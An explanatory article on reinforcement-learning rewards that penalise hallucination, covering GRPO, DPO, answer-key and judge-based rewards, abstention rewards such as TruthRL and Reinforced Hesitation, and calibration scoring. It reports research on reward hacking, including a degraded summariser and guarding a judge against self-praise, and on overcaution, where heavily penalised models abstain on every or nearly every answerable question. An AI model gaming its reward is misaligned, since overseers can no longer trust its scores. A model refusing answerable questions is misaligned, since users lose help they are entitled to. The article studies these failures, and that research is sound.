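# Automatic reinforcement-learning rewards that penalise hallucinations and other unwanted outputs

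## Hallucination, reinforcement learning and what counts as an automatic reward

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write about as fluently when they are wrong as when they are right. Researchers call a model's plausible but false or unsupported statements hallucinations. Reinforcement learning is one way to reduce them. The model produces outputs, each output receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely.

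In the best-known form of reinforcement learning for language models, the reward comes from human opinion. People compare answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer. An automatic reward replaces those comparisons with a score from a program, a fact-checking pipeline, another model or a reading of the internal state of the model being trained. Automatic rewards can also penalise other unwanted outputs, such as harmful advice or flattery, although no answer key exists for these.

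Hallucinations can be extrinsic or intrinsic. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for measuring hallucinations, calls one extrinsic when it does not fit the model's training data and the prompt neither supports nor refutes it. In the paper's example, a user asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, and the model praises its collection of novels. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt or a document in it. Suppose a document says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" is an intrinsic hallucination, even though it is true.

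Bang and colleagues distinguish hallucination from factual error. In their example of an error that is not a hallucination, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Games. By December 2024 that was wrong, but it agrees with the training data. The distinction is principled but hard to build a reward on, because reward designers check outputs against Wikipedia, web pages or an answer key, not against the whole training corpus. An up-to-date web page would count against the Tokyo answer. Most work on rewards therefore uses a looser definition, in which an extrinsic hallucination is a claim that either the training data or what is known about the world does not support. In older research on summarisation, as *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) recounts, an extrinsic hallucination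 could be a correct fact that was missing from the source text.

### One training step

In reinforcement learning, the model is called the policy. It gives each possible output y a probability π(y | x) for a prompt x. A training step begins with a prompt, such as a request for a short biography of Mary Wollstonecraft. The policy produces several different biographies, called rollouts, and a scorer gives each one a reward r(x, y). The training program then changes the model's weights slightly so that higher-reward rollouts become more probable and lower-reward ones less probable. The next step draws fresh rollouts from the changed model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, 2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, using 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question, or 512 rollouts per step.

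Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, does not score whether an answer is true. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A model that almost always writes "idk, probably Paris?" is almost always right, but it incurs a very high loss whenever the training text is worded differently. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and places, including Antarctica, can have a much lower loss. A reward can instead give every wording of the true answer the same score and give wrong answers such as Antarctica a lower one.

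Training on reward alone tends to go wrong, however. A reward is a stand-in for what its designers want, and enough optimisation produces outputs that score well for reasons they did not intend, a problem known as reward hacking. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that optimising a summariser against a model of human preferences made its summaries worse past a certain point. One summary, of a post about taking up gymnastics, begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons".

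The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, a cost for drifting from the model's starting behaviour. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

E( r(x, y) ) − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

where E is the average over prompts and rollouts, π₀ is the starting model and β sets how much drift costs. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) over outputs drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the new one puts probability on outputs that were rare under the old one.

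This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal policy is the starting model reweighted by reward. If one answer scores a point more than another, the odds in its favour rise by a factor of exp(1/β): about 2.7 when β is 1, and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. An output with no probability under the starting model stays at zero whatever its reward.

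Current practice is to set β very low. Guo and colleagues used 0.001, as did Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, for the larger of the two models they trained against hallucination. Taken at face value, this value means a one-point difference in reward would multiply the odds by exp(1000), so the penalty slows the drift more than it limits how far the model can eventually drift. As a further safeguard, Chen and colleagues ended training if a model lost more than 10% on any of their tests of general ability. Guo and colleagues instead replaced π₀ with the latest policy every 400 steps, which lets the model drift further. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the penalty.

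An update also requires a standard of comparison, since a reward of 0 may be good for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm in both of these projects, takes the standard from the other rollouts for the same prompt. Each rollout gets an advantage:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model answers one factual question in four rollouts: one is correct, two say "I don't know" and one is wrong. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1, whereas ordinary scoring doesn't penalise wrong guesses. The four rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.71. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.41 for the correct answer, 0 for each abstention and −1.41 for the wrong answer. The update therefore reinforces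 the correct answer as strongly as it discourages the wrong one, and it doesn't directly reinforce or discourage the abstentions.

On a harder question, the same scoring rule can favour abstention. With rewards of 0, 0, 0 and −1, the mean is −0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each "I don't know" has an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong answer has one of −1.73. When all four rewards are equal, the prompt contributes no learning signal. GRPO usually runs with many more samples per prompt than older algorithms because each advantage depends on the other samples' rewards, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

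GRPO also has a clipping rule, which removes the gain from shifting a rollout's probability beyond a set ratio in one update. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two variants that change other parts of the algorithm. Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation to remove a bias, and DAPO discards prompts for which no rollout succeeds.

### How human preferences enter training

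Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds its reward from human preference labels, which record which of two or more outputs people preferred. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Their 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. Labellers then ranked the model's outputs on 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict those rankings. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry assumption that the probability of people preferring output A to output B is σ( r(A) − r(B) ), where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function. If A scores one point higher than B, people should prefer it 73% of the time. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement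 learning to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored more highly, on 31,000 prompts without human labels. On tasks where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Preference labels can thus reduce hallucination, though they record only what people preferred, and those preferences have biases.

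Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without sampling rollouts during training. Rafailov and colleagues took the formula for the ideal policy and solved it for the reward, which gives β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Under Bradley–Terry only the difference between two rewards matters, so the extra term cancels and the policy's own probabilities take the reward's place. In the standard recipe, people choose between two outputs of the starting model. For a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻, training then minimises

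−log σ( β · log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β · log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) )

This raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

That formula does not require a person to choose the preferred response, and Tian and colleagues used a program instead. They sampled ten biographies for each of 288 people, scored every biography for truthfulness by machine, and treated the higher scorer in each pair as the preferred one. This gives 12,960 pairs, minus any ties, with no human labels. Whether the signal is automatic depends only on the source of the score, which is chosen separately from the training algorithm.

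### What it costs to have people check facts

People could in principle reward truth directly by checking every claim in every rollout, but this is expensive. Using figures from 2023, Tian and colleagues estimate that a professional fact-checker takes about 9 minutes to check one model-written biography, and that checking 505 of them costs about $2,000.

Those figures come from *FActScore* by Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), who asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people. They paid freelancers with fact-checking experience $15 to $25 an hour to compare the biographies with English Wikipedia, which cost about $4 per biography. Much of the expense comes from the density of claims in such text. A typical biography contained 26 to 41 separate facts in 110 to 155 words.

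One step of the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run had 512 rollouts, almost exactly the size of that whole data set. At the same rates, human checking would add about 77 hours of labour and $2,000 to each step, or about $21 million over all 10,400 steps, which explains why nobody trains this way. The total is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because DeepSeek's run was on mathematics, code and logic, and a run for factuality could be far shorter.

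Preference labels take less work, because a labeller only has to choose between outputs and the reward model can then score any number of new rollouts. Collecting them can still be a lot of work, and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) reports 60,000 human labels for summarisation. The labels also cover only the kinds of output the labellers saw, which OpenAI later gave as a reason why its reward model for summaries was only a proxy for what people want.

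### Who or what produces the score

A reward is automatic if a program computes it during training and no person has judged or compared the model's outputs to produce it. The second condition excludes RLHF, whose reward model runs without anyone present but predicts human choices using comparisons people made earlier. Automatic rewards still depend on human work, but at other points that vary with the source of the score.

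The simplest automatic reward comes from a fixed rule about the form of an output. Guo and colleagues rewarded DeepSeek-R1-Zero for putting its reasoning between designated tags. For the later DeepSeek-R1, they added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, because the earlier model mixed English and Chinese. Such rules require no labelled data, but somebody has to decide what to count, and that decision can involve a good deal of human judgement. The language reward, for example, made the model slightly worse at its tasks, but the team kept it because people find text in one language easier to read.

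When questions have known answers, a program can check responses against an answer key. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to give its final answer to a mathematics problem in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a rule could compare it with the known solution. For programming problems, the scorer ran the code against prepared test cases. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. People still have to collect the questions, make sure that the key is right and write tests that catch bad code. They must also decide what to reward and by how much, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) treats as a separate problem because a reliable check of the outcome does not settle it.

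No answer key lists every true sentence that a biography might contain, so for open-ended text designers use a verifier with retrieved documents, a model that compares the output with evidence from a search. Chen and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and used GPT-4.1 to select those that called for checkable facts. Before training, they collected up to ten web pages per prompt through Google's search interface and dropped any prompt with fewer than three. During training, a program picked the eight most relevant passages for each rollout, and the language model Qwen3-32B checked the rollout for contradictions with them. The reward was 1 if it found none and 0 otherwise, so a false claim that no retrieved passage contradicted did not lower the reward. Nobody read the rollouts, but users had written the prompts, the researchers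 had written the verifier's instructions, and the evidence depended on what the web pages contained.

Whether an answer is tactful or complete is not something a search can settle, and for such qualities the score usually comes from an LLM judge, a language model with instructions to grade outputs. The instructions often take the form of a rubric, a list of criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as a weighted sum:

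r(x, y) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

where s₁ is the judge's score on the first criterion and w₁ its weight. One fixed set of principles, often called a constitution, can serve for all prompts, or a model can draw up a fresh checklist for each. Human work remains in the principles, the weights and the wording of the judge's instructions, which can itself shift the scores. It remains in the judge's own training as well. Most chat models have been through some form of RLHF, so a judge of that kind passes on human preferences at one remove.

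DeepSeek-R1 shows how closely training with an automatic reward can resemble RLHF. Its reward model for helpfulness was trained on 66,000 preference pairs, as in RLHF, but the preferences came from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. Guo and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair four times with the order of the answers randomised, averaged the results and kept only the pairs with a clear difference. The reward is automatic by the definition above only because a model, rather than people, supplied the preferences.

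A judge's score can also come from its internal activations instead of its written verdict. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), small judges did best when a probe, a small classifier that reads a concept from a model's activations, extracted the score. People or a stronger model must supply the labelled examples used to train the probe.

The model's own signals can replace outside evidence. In one of their methods, Tian and colleagues turned each claim in a biography into a question, sampled 20 answers to it and measured how far the answers agreed. If a model gives 1955 as Yo-Yo Ma's year of birth with probability 0.7 and 1953 with probability 0.3, the expected confidence is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and the biography's score is the average over all its claims. They took the samples from one base model, Llama-1-7b, even when training its successor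 Llama-2, so the signal can come from a closely related model instead of the one being trained. Other designs reward agreement between several lines of reasoning, or apply a probe to the policy itself. People still write the prompts that split text into claims and questions, and a probe again requires labelled examples. The sampling method also depends on calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A model that consistently gives the same wrong birth year would still score well.

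Working systems often mix these sources. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts what an agent's software environment will return after each action. An LLM judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and the mean is multiplied by five to give a score from 5 to 25. Some of the data also comes with code that checks the prediction and gives it 0 or 25. The developers combined the judge and code rewards in a nine-to-one ratio, keeping the code to guard against reward hacking. They also showed the judge only the prediction, so that self-praise in the reasoning before it could not raise the score.

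## Rewards that penalise wrong answers and tolerate "I don't know"

When questions have known answers, a reward against hallucination needs only an answer key and scores for a correct answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". Ordinary accuracy scoring gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score, so a model loses nothing by guessing. If "I don't know" scores higher than a wrong answer, a model can lose reward by guessing, and the size of the gap determines how sure it should be before it answers.

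### Why right-or-wrong grading makes guessing optimal

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues compare a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. The student does best by answering every question, even if that means guessing. The same researchers published a revised version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in April 2026.

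The argument begins with pre-training. A model can learn spelling from regularities in text, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. To show what follows from this, Kalai and colleagues turn the language model into a classifier, which calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a cut-off. They test the classifier on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors, and prove that

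rate of errors in the model's own output ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid to erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, the ratio should be small because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, and δ should be small after pre-training because pre-training pushes models towards calibration. In a related result, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

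Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but the usual benchmarks give developers little reason to teach this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. It has a language model grade chats on a ten-point scale. By their reading of its instructions, "I don't know" might earn a 3 or 4, while a fair answer with some hallucinations earns a 5 or 6.

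Under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining always scores 0 and is never the best choice. If there are finitely many possible responses and at least one is correct, then some response has a greater than zero chance of being correct, whatever probabilities the model assigns, so its expected score is above 0. For example, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being someone's birthday.

The last premise is that developers choose their data, architectures and algorithms partly by benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues use SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, to illustrate the problem. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and it abstained on the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors.

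They also had four commercial models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four, but also reduced accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change, but its score with a point off for each wrong answer rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

This premise about developers is the weakest part of the argument. The experiment shows that judging by accuracy can make a useful change look bad, but it doesn't measure how often developers reject such changes. OpenAI concedes in its summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI released it although it abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions, which lowered its accuracy.

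Kalai and colleagues argue that even if search tools and larger models improve accuracy, some questions will always lack an available answer, such as the birthday of someone who never published it. They acknowledge that sorting responses into correct, wrong and abstaining leaves no place for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1955".

In reinforcement learning with an answer key, the score is the reward, so training raises it directly. The argument therefore no longer depends on what developers do with benchmark scores.

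### What training on correctness alone does to abstention

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this on four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, and every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Abstaining therefore earned the same as a wrong guess, but a guess was sometimes right.

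They then gave the models three sets of unanswerable questions, two of mathematics problems and one of factual questions such as where all aliens are located. On one mathematics set, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of the questions before training and 8% afterwards. Refusal rates fell for every model on every set, and 11 of the 12 final rates were below 10%.

As a remedy, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for answering "I don't know" to those. OpenAI's o3-mini created the unanswerable problems by altering ordinary ones, for example by deleting a number needed for the solution. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate from 1% of the questions in each set after ordinary training to between 73% and 94%. Its accuracy on ordinary mathematics benchmarks fell by 0 to 8 percentage points. The smallest model barely changed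 when 10% of the problems were unanswerable and needed 30%.

Suppose a model assigns probability u to a question being unanswerable and probability p to its own answer being correct. Under this reward, abstaining earns u on average and answering earns p, so the model should abstain only when u is larger. If a problem clearly has an answer but is far too hard for the model, u is close to zero and guessing remains optimal. The reward therefore trains a model to detect unanswerable questions more than to abstain when it doesn't know the answer.

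The same calculation may explain why larger shares of unanswerable problems reduced accuracy. If a model couldn't tell unanswerable problems from answerable ones, then with a 10% share it should abstain whenever its chance of being right was below 10%. With a 50% share, answering could never have a higher expected reward than abstaining. In the experiment, a 50% share lowered the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from about 36% to 25%.

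The experiment makes the remedy hard to judge for two reasons. When two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's altered problems, about 13% failed the check, so training probably rewarded some refusals of solvable problems. The tests also included no ordinary, answerable factual questions, so Qwen2.5-7B's 94% refusal rate on unanswerable ones could mean that it detects them or that it now refuses most questions outside mathematics.

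### The confidence threshold

A penalty for wrong answers deals with ignorance more directly. Let a correct answer earn +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If a model's answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when

p > L / (1 + L)

With L = 0, which is ordinary accuracy scoring, the model should always answer. With L = 1, it should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. This threshold rises to 75% with L = 3 and 90% with L = 9.

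A designer can instead keep the rewards for right and wrong at +1 and −1 and vary the reward a for abstaining. Answering then earns 2p − 1 on average, which exceeds a when

p > (1 + a) / 2

Setting a = 0 again gives a threshold of 50%, and a = 0.5 gives 75%. The two schemes differ only in the offset and scale of their rewards. Kalai and colleagues point out that a penalty of L for errors creates the same incentive as scoring 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and L/(1 + L) for an abstention. Under GRPO the equivalence is exact, because advantages don't depend on offset or scale.

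GRPO also applies the threshold to each group of rollouts. Suppose a group has c correct answers and w wrong ones, plus some abstentions. An abstention gets a positive advantage if its reward is above the group's mean, which happens when

c / (c + w) < (1 + a) / 2

Training reinforces "I don't know" when the share of correct answers among the attempts falls below the threshold. With a = 0, this happens when wrong answers outnumber correct ones. The model can learn when to abstain without calculating p, as long as it learns which questions resemble those it usually gets wrong. If it can't tell these questions from others, no penalty will make it abstain on the right ones.

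### TruthRL

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a binary reward with a ternary one. The binary reward was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, including "I don't know", so in the notation above, a is −1 and the threshold is 0. The ternary reward gave abstentions 0 instead, which raises the threshold to 50%.

Their example compares two rollouts, one that abstains and one that hallucinates. Under the binary reward, both receive −1, so the model learns nothing from the pair. Under the ternary reward, they receive 0 and −1, which gives the abstention an advantage of +1 and the hallucination an advantage of −1.

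Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions with up to 50 web pages for each question. A language model checked each answer against a reference answer. They tested the trained models on CRAG and three other sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. The averages over the four sets, in per cent, were as follows.

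| Model and setting | Before training: correct / wrong | Binary reward: correct / wrong | Ternary reward: correct / wrong | Accuracy lost against binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no documents | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 | 5.7 points |
| Qwen, no documents | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 | 10.0 points |
| Llama, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 | 7.8 points |
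| Qwen, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 | 10.3 points |

The binary reward gave the highest accuracy and almost eliminated abstention. The ternary reward led to 60% to 82% fewer wrong answers than the binary reward, but accuracy was 6 to 10 points lower. Compared with the untrained models, the ternary reward raised average accuracy only for Llama with documents and lowered it by 1 to 4 points in the other three settings. Wei and colleagues nonetheless describe their method as improving accuracy as well as reducing hallucination.

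The ternary models seem to have abstained mostly on questions they would have got wrong. For Qwen without documents, switching from the binary to the ternary reward cut correct answers by 10.0 percentage points and wrong answers by 57.7. If the two models had roughly the same knowledge, only about 15% of the withheld answers would have been correct, far below the 50% threshold. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method got right, the ternary Llama model abstained 84.5% of the time and answered the rest wrongly, while the binary one answered nearly all the questions wrongly.

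Wei and colleagues then trained Llama with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The next table shows their results on CRAG with documents, alongside the threshold that each reward implies. The row for −1 shows the results for the binary reward.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
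| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 68% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 76% |

As the derivation predicts, each increase in the threshold brought more abstention and fewer errors. The sizes of the changes match the prediction less well. When the threshold rises from 50% to 75%, a model should stop answering questions on which its chance of being right is between those figures. Llama's correct answers fell by 6.1 points and its wrong answers by 3.6, so about 63% of the withheld answers would have been right, which is within the expected range. When the threshold rose from 25% to 50%, only about 13% would have been right, which is below the expected range. The model with the lower threshold had apparently been answering many questions on which it should have abstained. These comparisons are rough because they assume that separately trained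 models differ only in how readily they abstain.

The model also seems overconfident in the last row. If it answered only when it was more than 75% likely to be right, its accuracy on those answers should be well above 75%, but it was 76%. A reward can make a model withhold answers it has reason to doubt, but the model has no reason to suspect some of its errors.

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance. That conclusion depends on their measure, accuracy minus the rate of wrong answers, which also counts abstentions as 0. If an abstention were worth half a correct answer, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score 51.6, compared with 49.2 for the one trained with 0.

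Wei and colleagues also tested more elaborate rewards. In one variant, they sampled 256 answers to each training question in advance, marked the question as beyond the model's knowledge if none was correct, and gave +1 for abstaining on it. This reduced errors under the binary reward from an average of 47.7% to 38.3%, but made no useful difference under the ternary one. They suspect that the labels went out of date as the model learned. Rewarding the quality of the reasoning as well as the answer didn't improve the main score either.

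Sampling fresh rollouts mattered more. After DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred response to questions marked as beyond the model's knowledge, the wrong-answer rate averaged 51.1%. Repeating DPO with new preference pairs lowered the rate to 31.7% by the third round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth. With GRPO and the ternary reward, the rate was 18.8%.

The approach also reduced wrong answers in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, from 28.6% to 21.0% across the four sets, while accuracy stayed at about 51%. GPT-5 got more questions right than the trained Llama model (about 65%), but also more wrong (28.3%).

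### Reinforced Hesitation

Wei and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining, whereas Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, varied the penalty for errors, over a much wider range. They called their method Reinforced Hesitation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 80,000 logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the model must work out which of five, six or seven characters are knights. The reward was +1 for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and the penalty for a wrong answer was 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 in six separate runs. The corresponding confidence thresholds for answering are 0%, 50%, 67%, 83%, 91% and 95%.

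With no penalty for wrong answers, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. Penalties of 1, 2 and 5 cut errors to a few per cent or less. The model abstained on most of the hard puzzles but on only about 5% to 15% of the easy ones, so it hadn't simply become reluctant to answer. With a penalty of 5, it solved 66% of the puzzles and got about 0.6% wrong.

No single model scored best under every error penalty. The model trained without a penalty scored 0.84 when grading did not penalise errors, but −2.36 when grading deducted 20 points for each error. The model trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.56 under the 20-point deduction.

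In the run with a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle. This wasn't optimal, even with such a severe penalty, because always abstaining scores 0, while the same network trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.56 under the same rules. The cause was probably the path that training took. At the start, about 40% of the responses ran past the length limit, and Mohamadi and colleagues penalised those at one and a half times the ordinary rate, which is 30 points in this run. The model could quickly avoid that penalty by abstaining. Once every rollout for a puzzle is an abstention, the group provides no training signal that could lead the model to answer again.

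The run with a penalty of 10 nearly ended the same way. Around step 80 of 312, the model was abstaining on more than 90% of even the easy puzzles, but its abstention rate on those later fell and settled at about 10%. A designer who wants a high threshold might therefore do better to raise the penalty gradually, although Mohamadi and colleagues didn't test this.

Abstentions did prove useful when each declined puzzle was passed to a model trained with a lower penalty, ending with one trained with no penalty. The chain solved 88% of the puzzles, with an average of 2.2 attempts each, but got 11.5% wrong because the last model guesses. These results come from one small model and one kind of puzzle, so the exact penalties at which behaviour changes are unlikely to carry over to other systems.

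### When models abstain too much

A model that declines every question never hallucinates, so a low hallucination rate doesn't by itself show that a model is useful. Wei and colleagues tested R-Tuning, a supervised method that teaches a model to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong before the training. The resulting model got only 6.4% of grade-school mathematics problems wrong, but it abstained on 91.3% of them. The model trained with the ternary reward abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%, slightly more than it solved before training.

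The checker can cause the same failure. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that checked answers with a rule-based check, wrong answers on CRAG fell to 3.6%, but the model got nothing right and abstained on everything else. This is probably because fixed rules reject correct answers in unexpected wording. Suppose the model's answer is correct with probability p, and the checker accepts a correct answer with probability v. With rewards of +1, 0 and −1, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when p × v is above 0.5. If v is below 0.5, abstaining earns more on average even when the model is certain of its answer. A checker's mistakes therefore do more harm under this reward than under ordinary accuracy scoring, where a rejected answer earns no less than an abstention.

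The reward for abstaining can also be too high. If it equals the reward for a correct answer, as in the retrieval-based reward of Chen and colleagues, the threshold is 100% and a model can never score higher by answering than by abstaining. Another part of the training then has to keep the model useful.

A fair test of these rewards counts correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and includes questions the model could answer before training. The experiments with TruthRL and Reinforced Hesitation do both, so their evidence is more convincing than a fall in hallucination alone would be.

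### Who should set the penalty

The size of the penalty determines how sure a model must be before it should answer, but someone still has to choose that penalty. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a made-up capacity limit for a lift. OpenAI's published specification for its models ranks a correct answer first, giving no answer second and a wrong answer last, but doesn't include the size of the gaps between them. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a penalty of 1 for help with homework and 100 for medical diagnosis, where the model would have to be more than 99% sure before answering.

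A fixed penalty in training builds one threshold into a model that may serve both purposes. The developer chooses that threshold for people with very different stakes, and they usually never learn what it is. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each level of risk, which is feasible for a hospital with a specialised system but awkward for a general chatbot.

Another option is to state the penalty in the prompt and let the model adjust. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this with 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it mostly failed. On 1,273 medical questions, no model ever abstained, even when the prompt set the penalty for a wrong answer at 100 points. In one mathematics problem with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 reasoned that "I don't know" was the safest reply but then gave a wrong number. The penalty had an effect only on difficult graduate-level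 science questions, where some models abstained more often. GPT-4o's abstentions rose from 5% to 21%.

Newer models do better but still answer too often. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with the scoring rule added to each question, a format they call an open rubric. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 for wrong answers, all four scored below zero, the score for declining every question.

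Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics for benchmarks, where the examiner can set the penalty for a wrong answer. These rubrics would also suit training, because a reward that matched the penalty in each prompt could teach one model to answer at many confidence thresholds. But Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that in ordinary use, people rarely say how sure they need an answer to be. A model could instead give a numerical confidence with its answer and let the reader apply their own threshold, provided training can make the number accurate.

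## Rewards for stating confidence accurately

A model is calibrated if, at every level of confidence, its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70 of every 100 answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy. Researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. A model that always states 100% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.40.

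Stated confidences can have a low ECE and still be useless. If the same model attached "60%" to every answer, its ECE would be zero, but a reader couldn't use the confidences to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance level is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

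### A reward that peaks at the true probability

A proper scoring rule grades a stated probability against the outcome so that stating the true probability earns the best average grade. Penalising the plain gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, does not achieve this. A model with a 70% chance of being right has an average gap of 0.42 if it says 70%, but only 0.30 if it says 100%, so the penalty encourages overclaiming. Squaring the gap fixes this. The squared gap is called the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who published it in 1950 as a way to grade weather forecasts.

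Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built a reward for language models on it, which they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With z equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

r = z − (q − z)²

A correct answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong one with full confidence earns −1. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the average reward is

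p · (1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p) · q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so a model maximises its average reward for a given answer by stating that answer's true chance of being right. The average reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If one candidate answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance, stating those chances gives average rewards of 0.36 and 0.09. Claiming certainty about the better candidate would give only 0.20.

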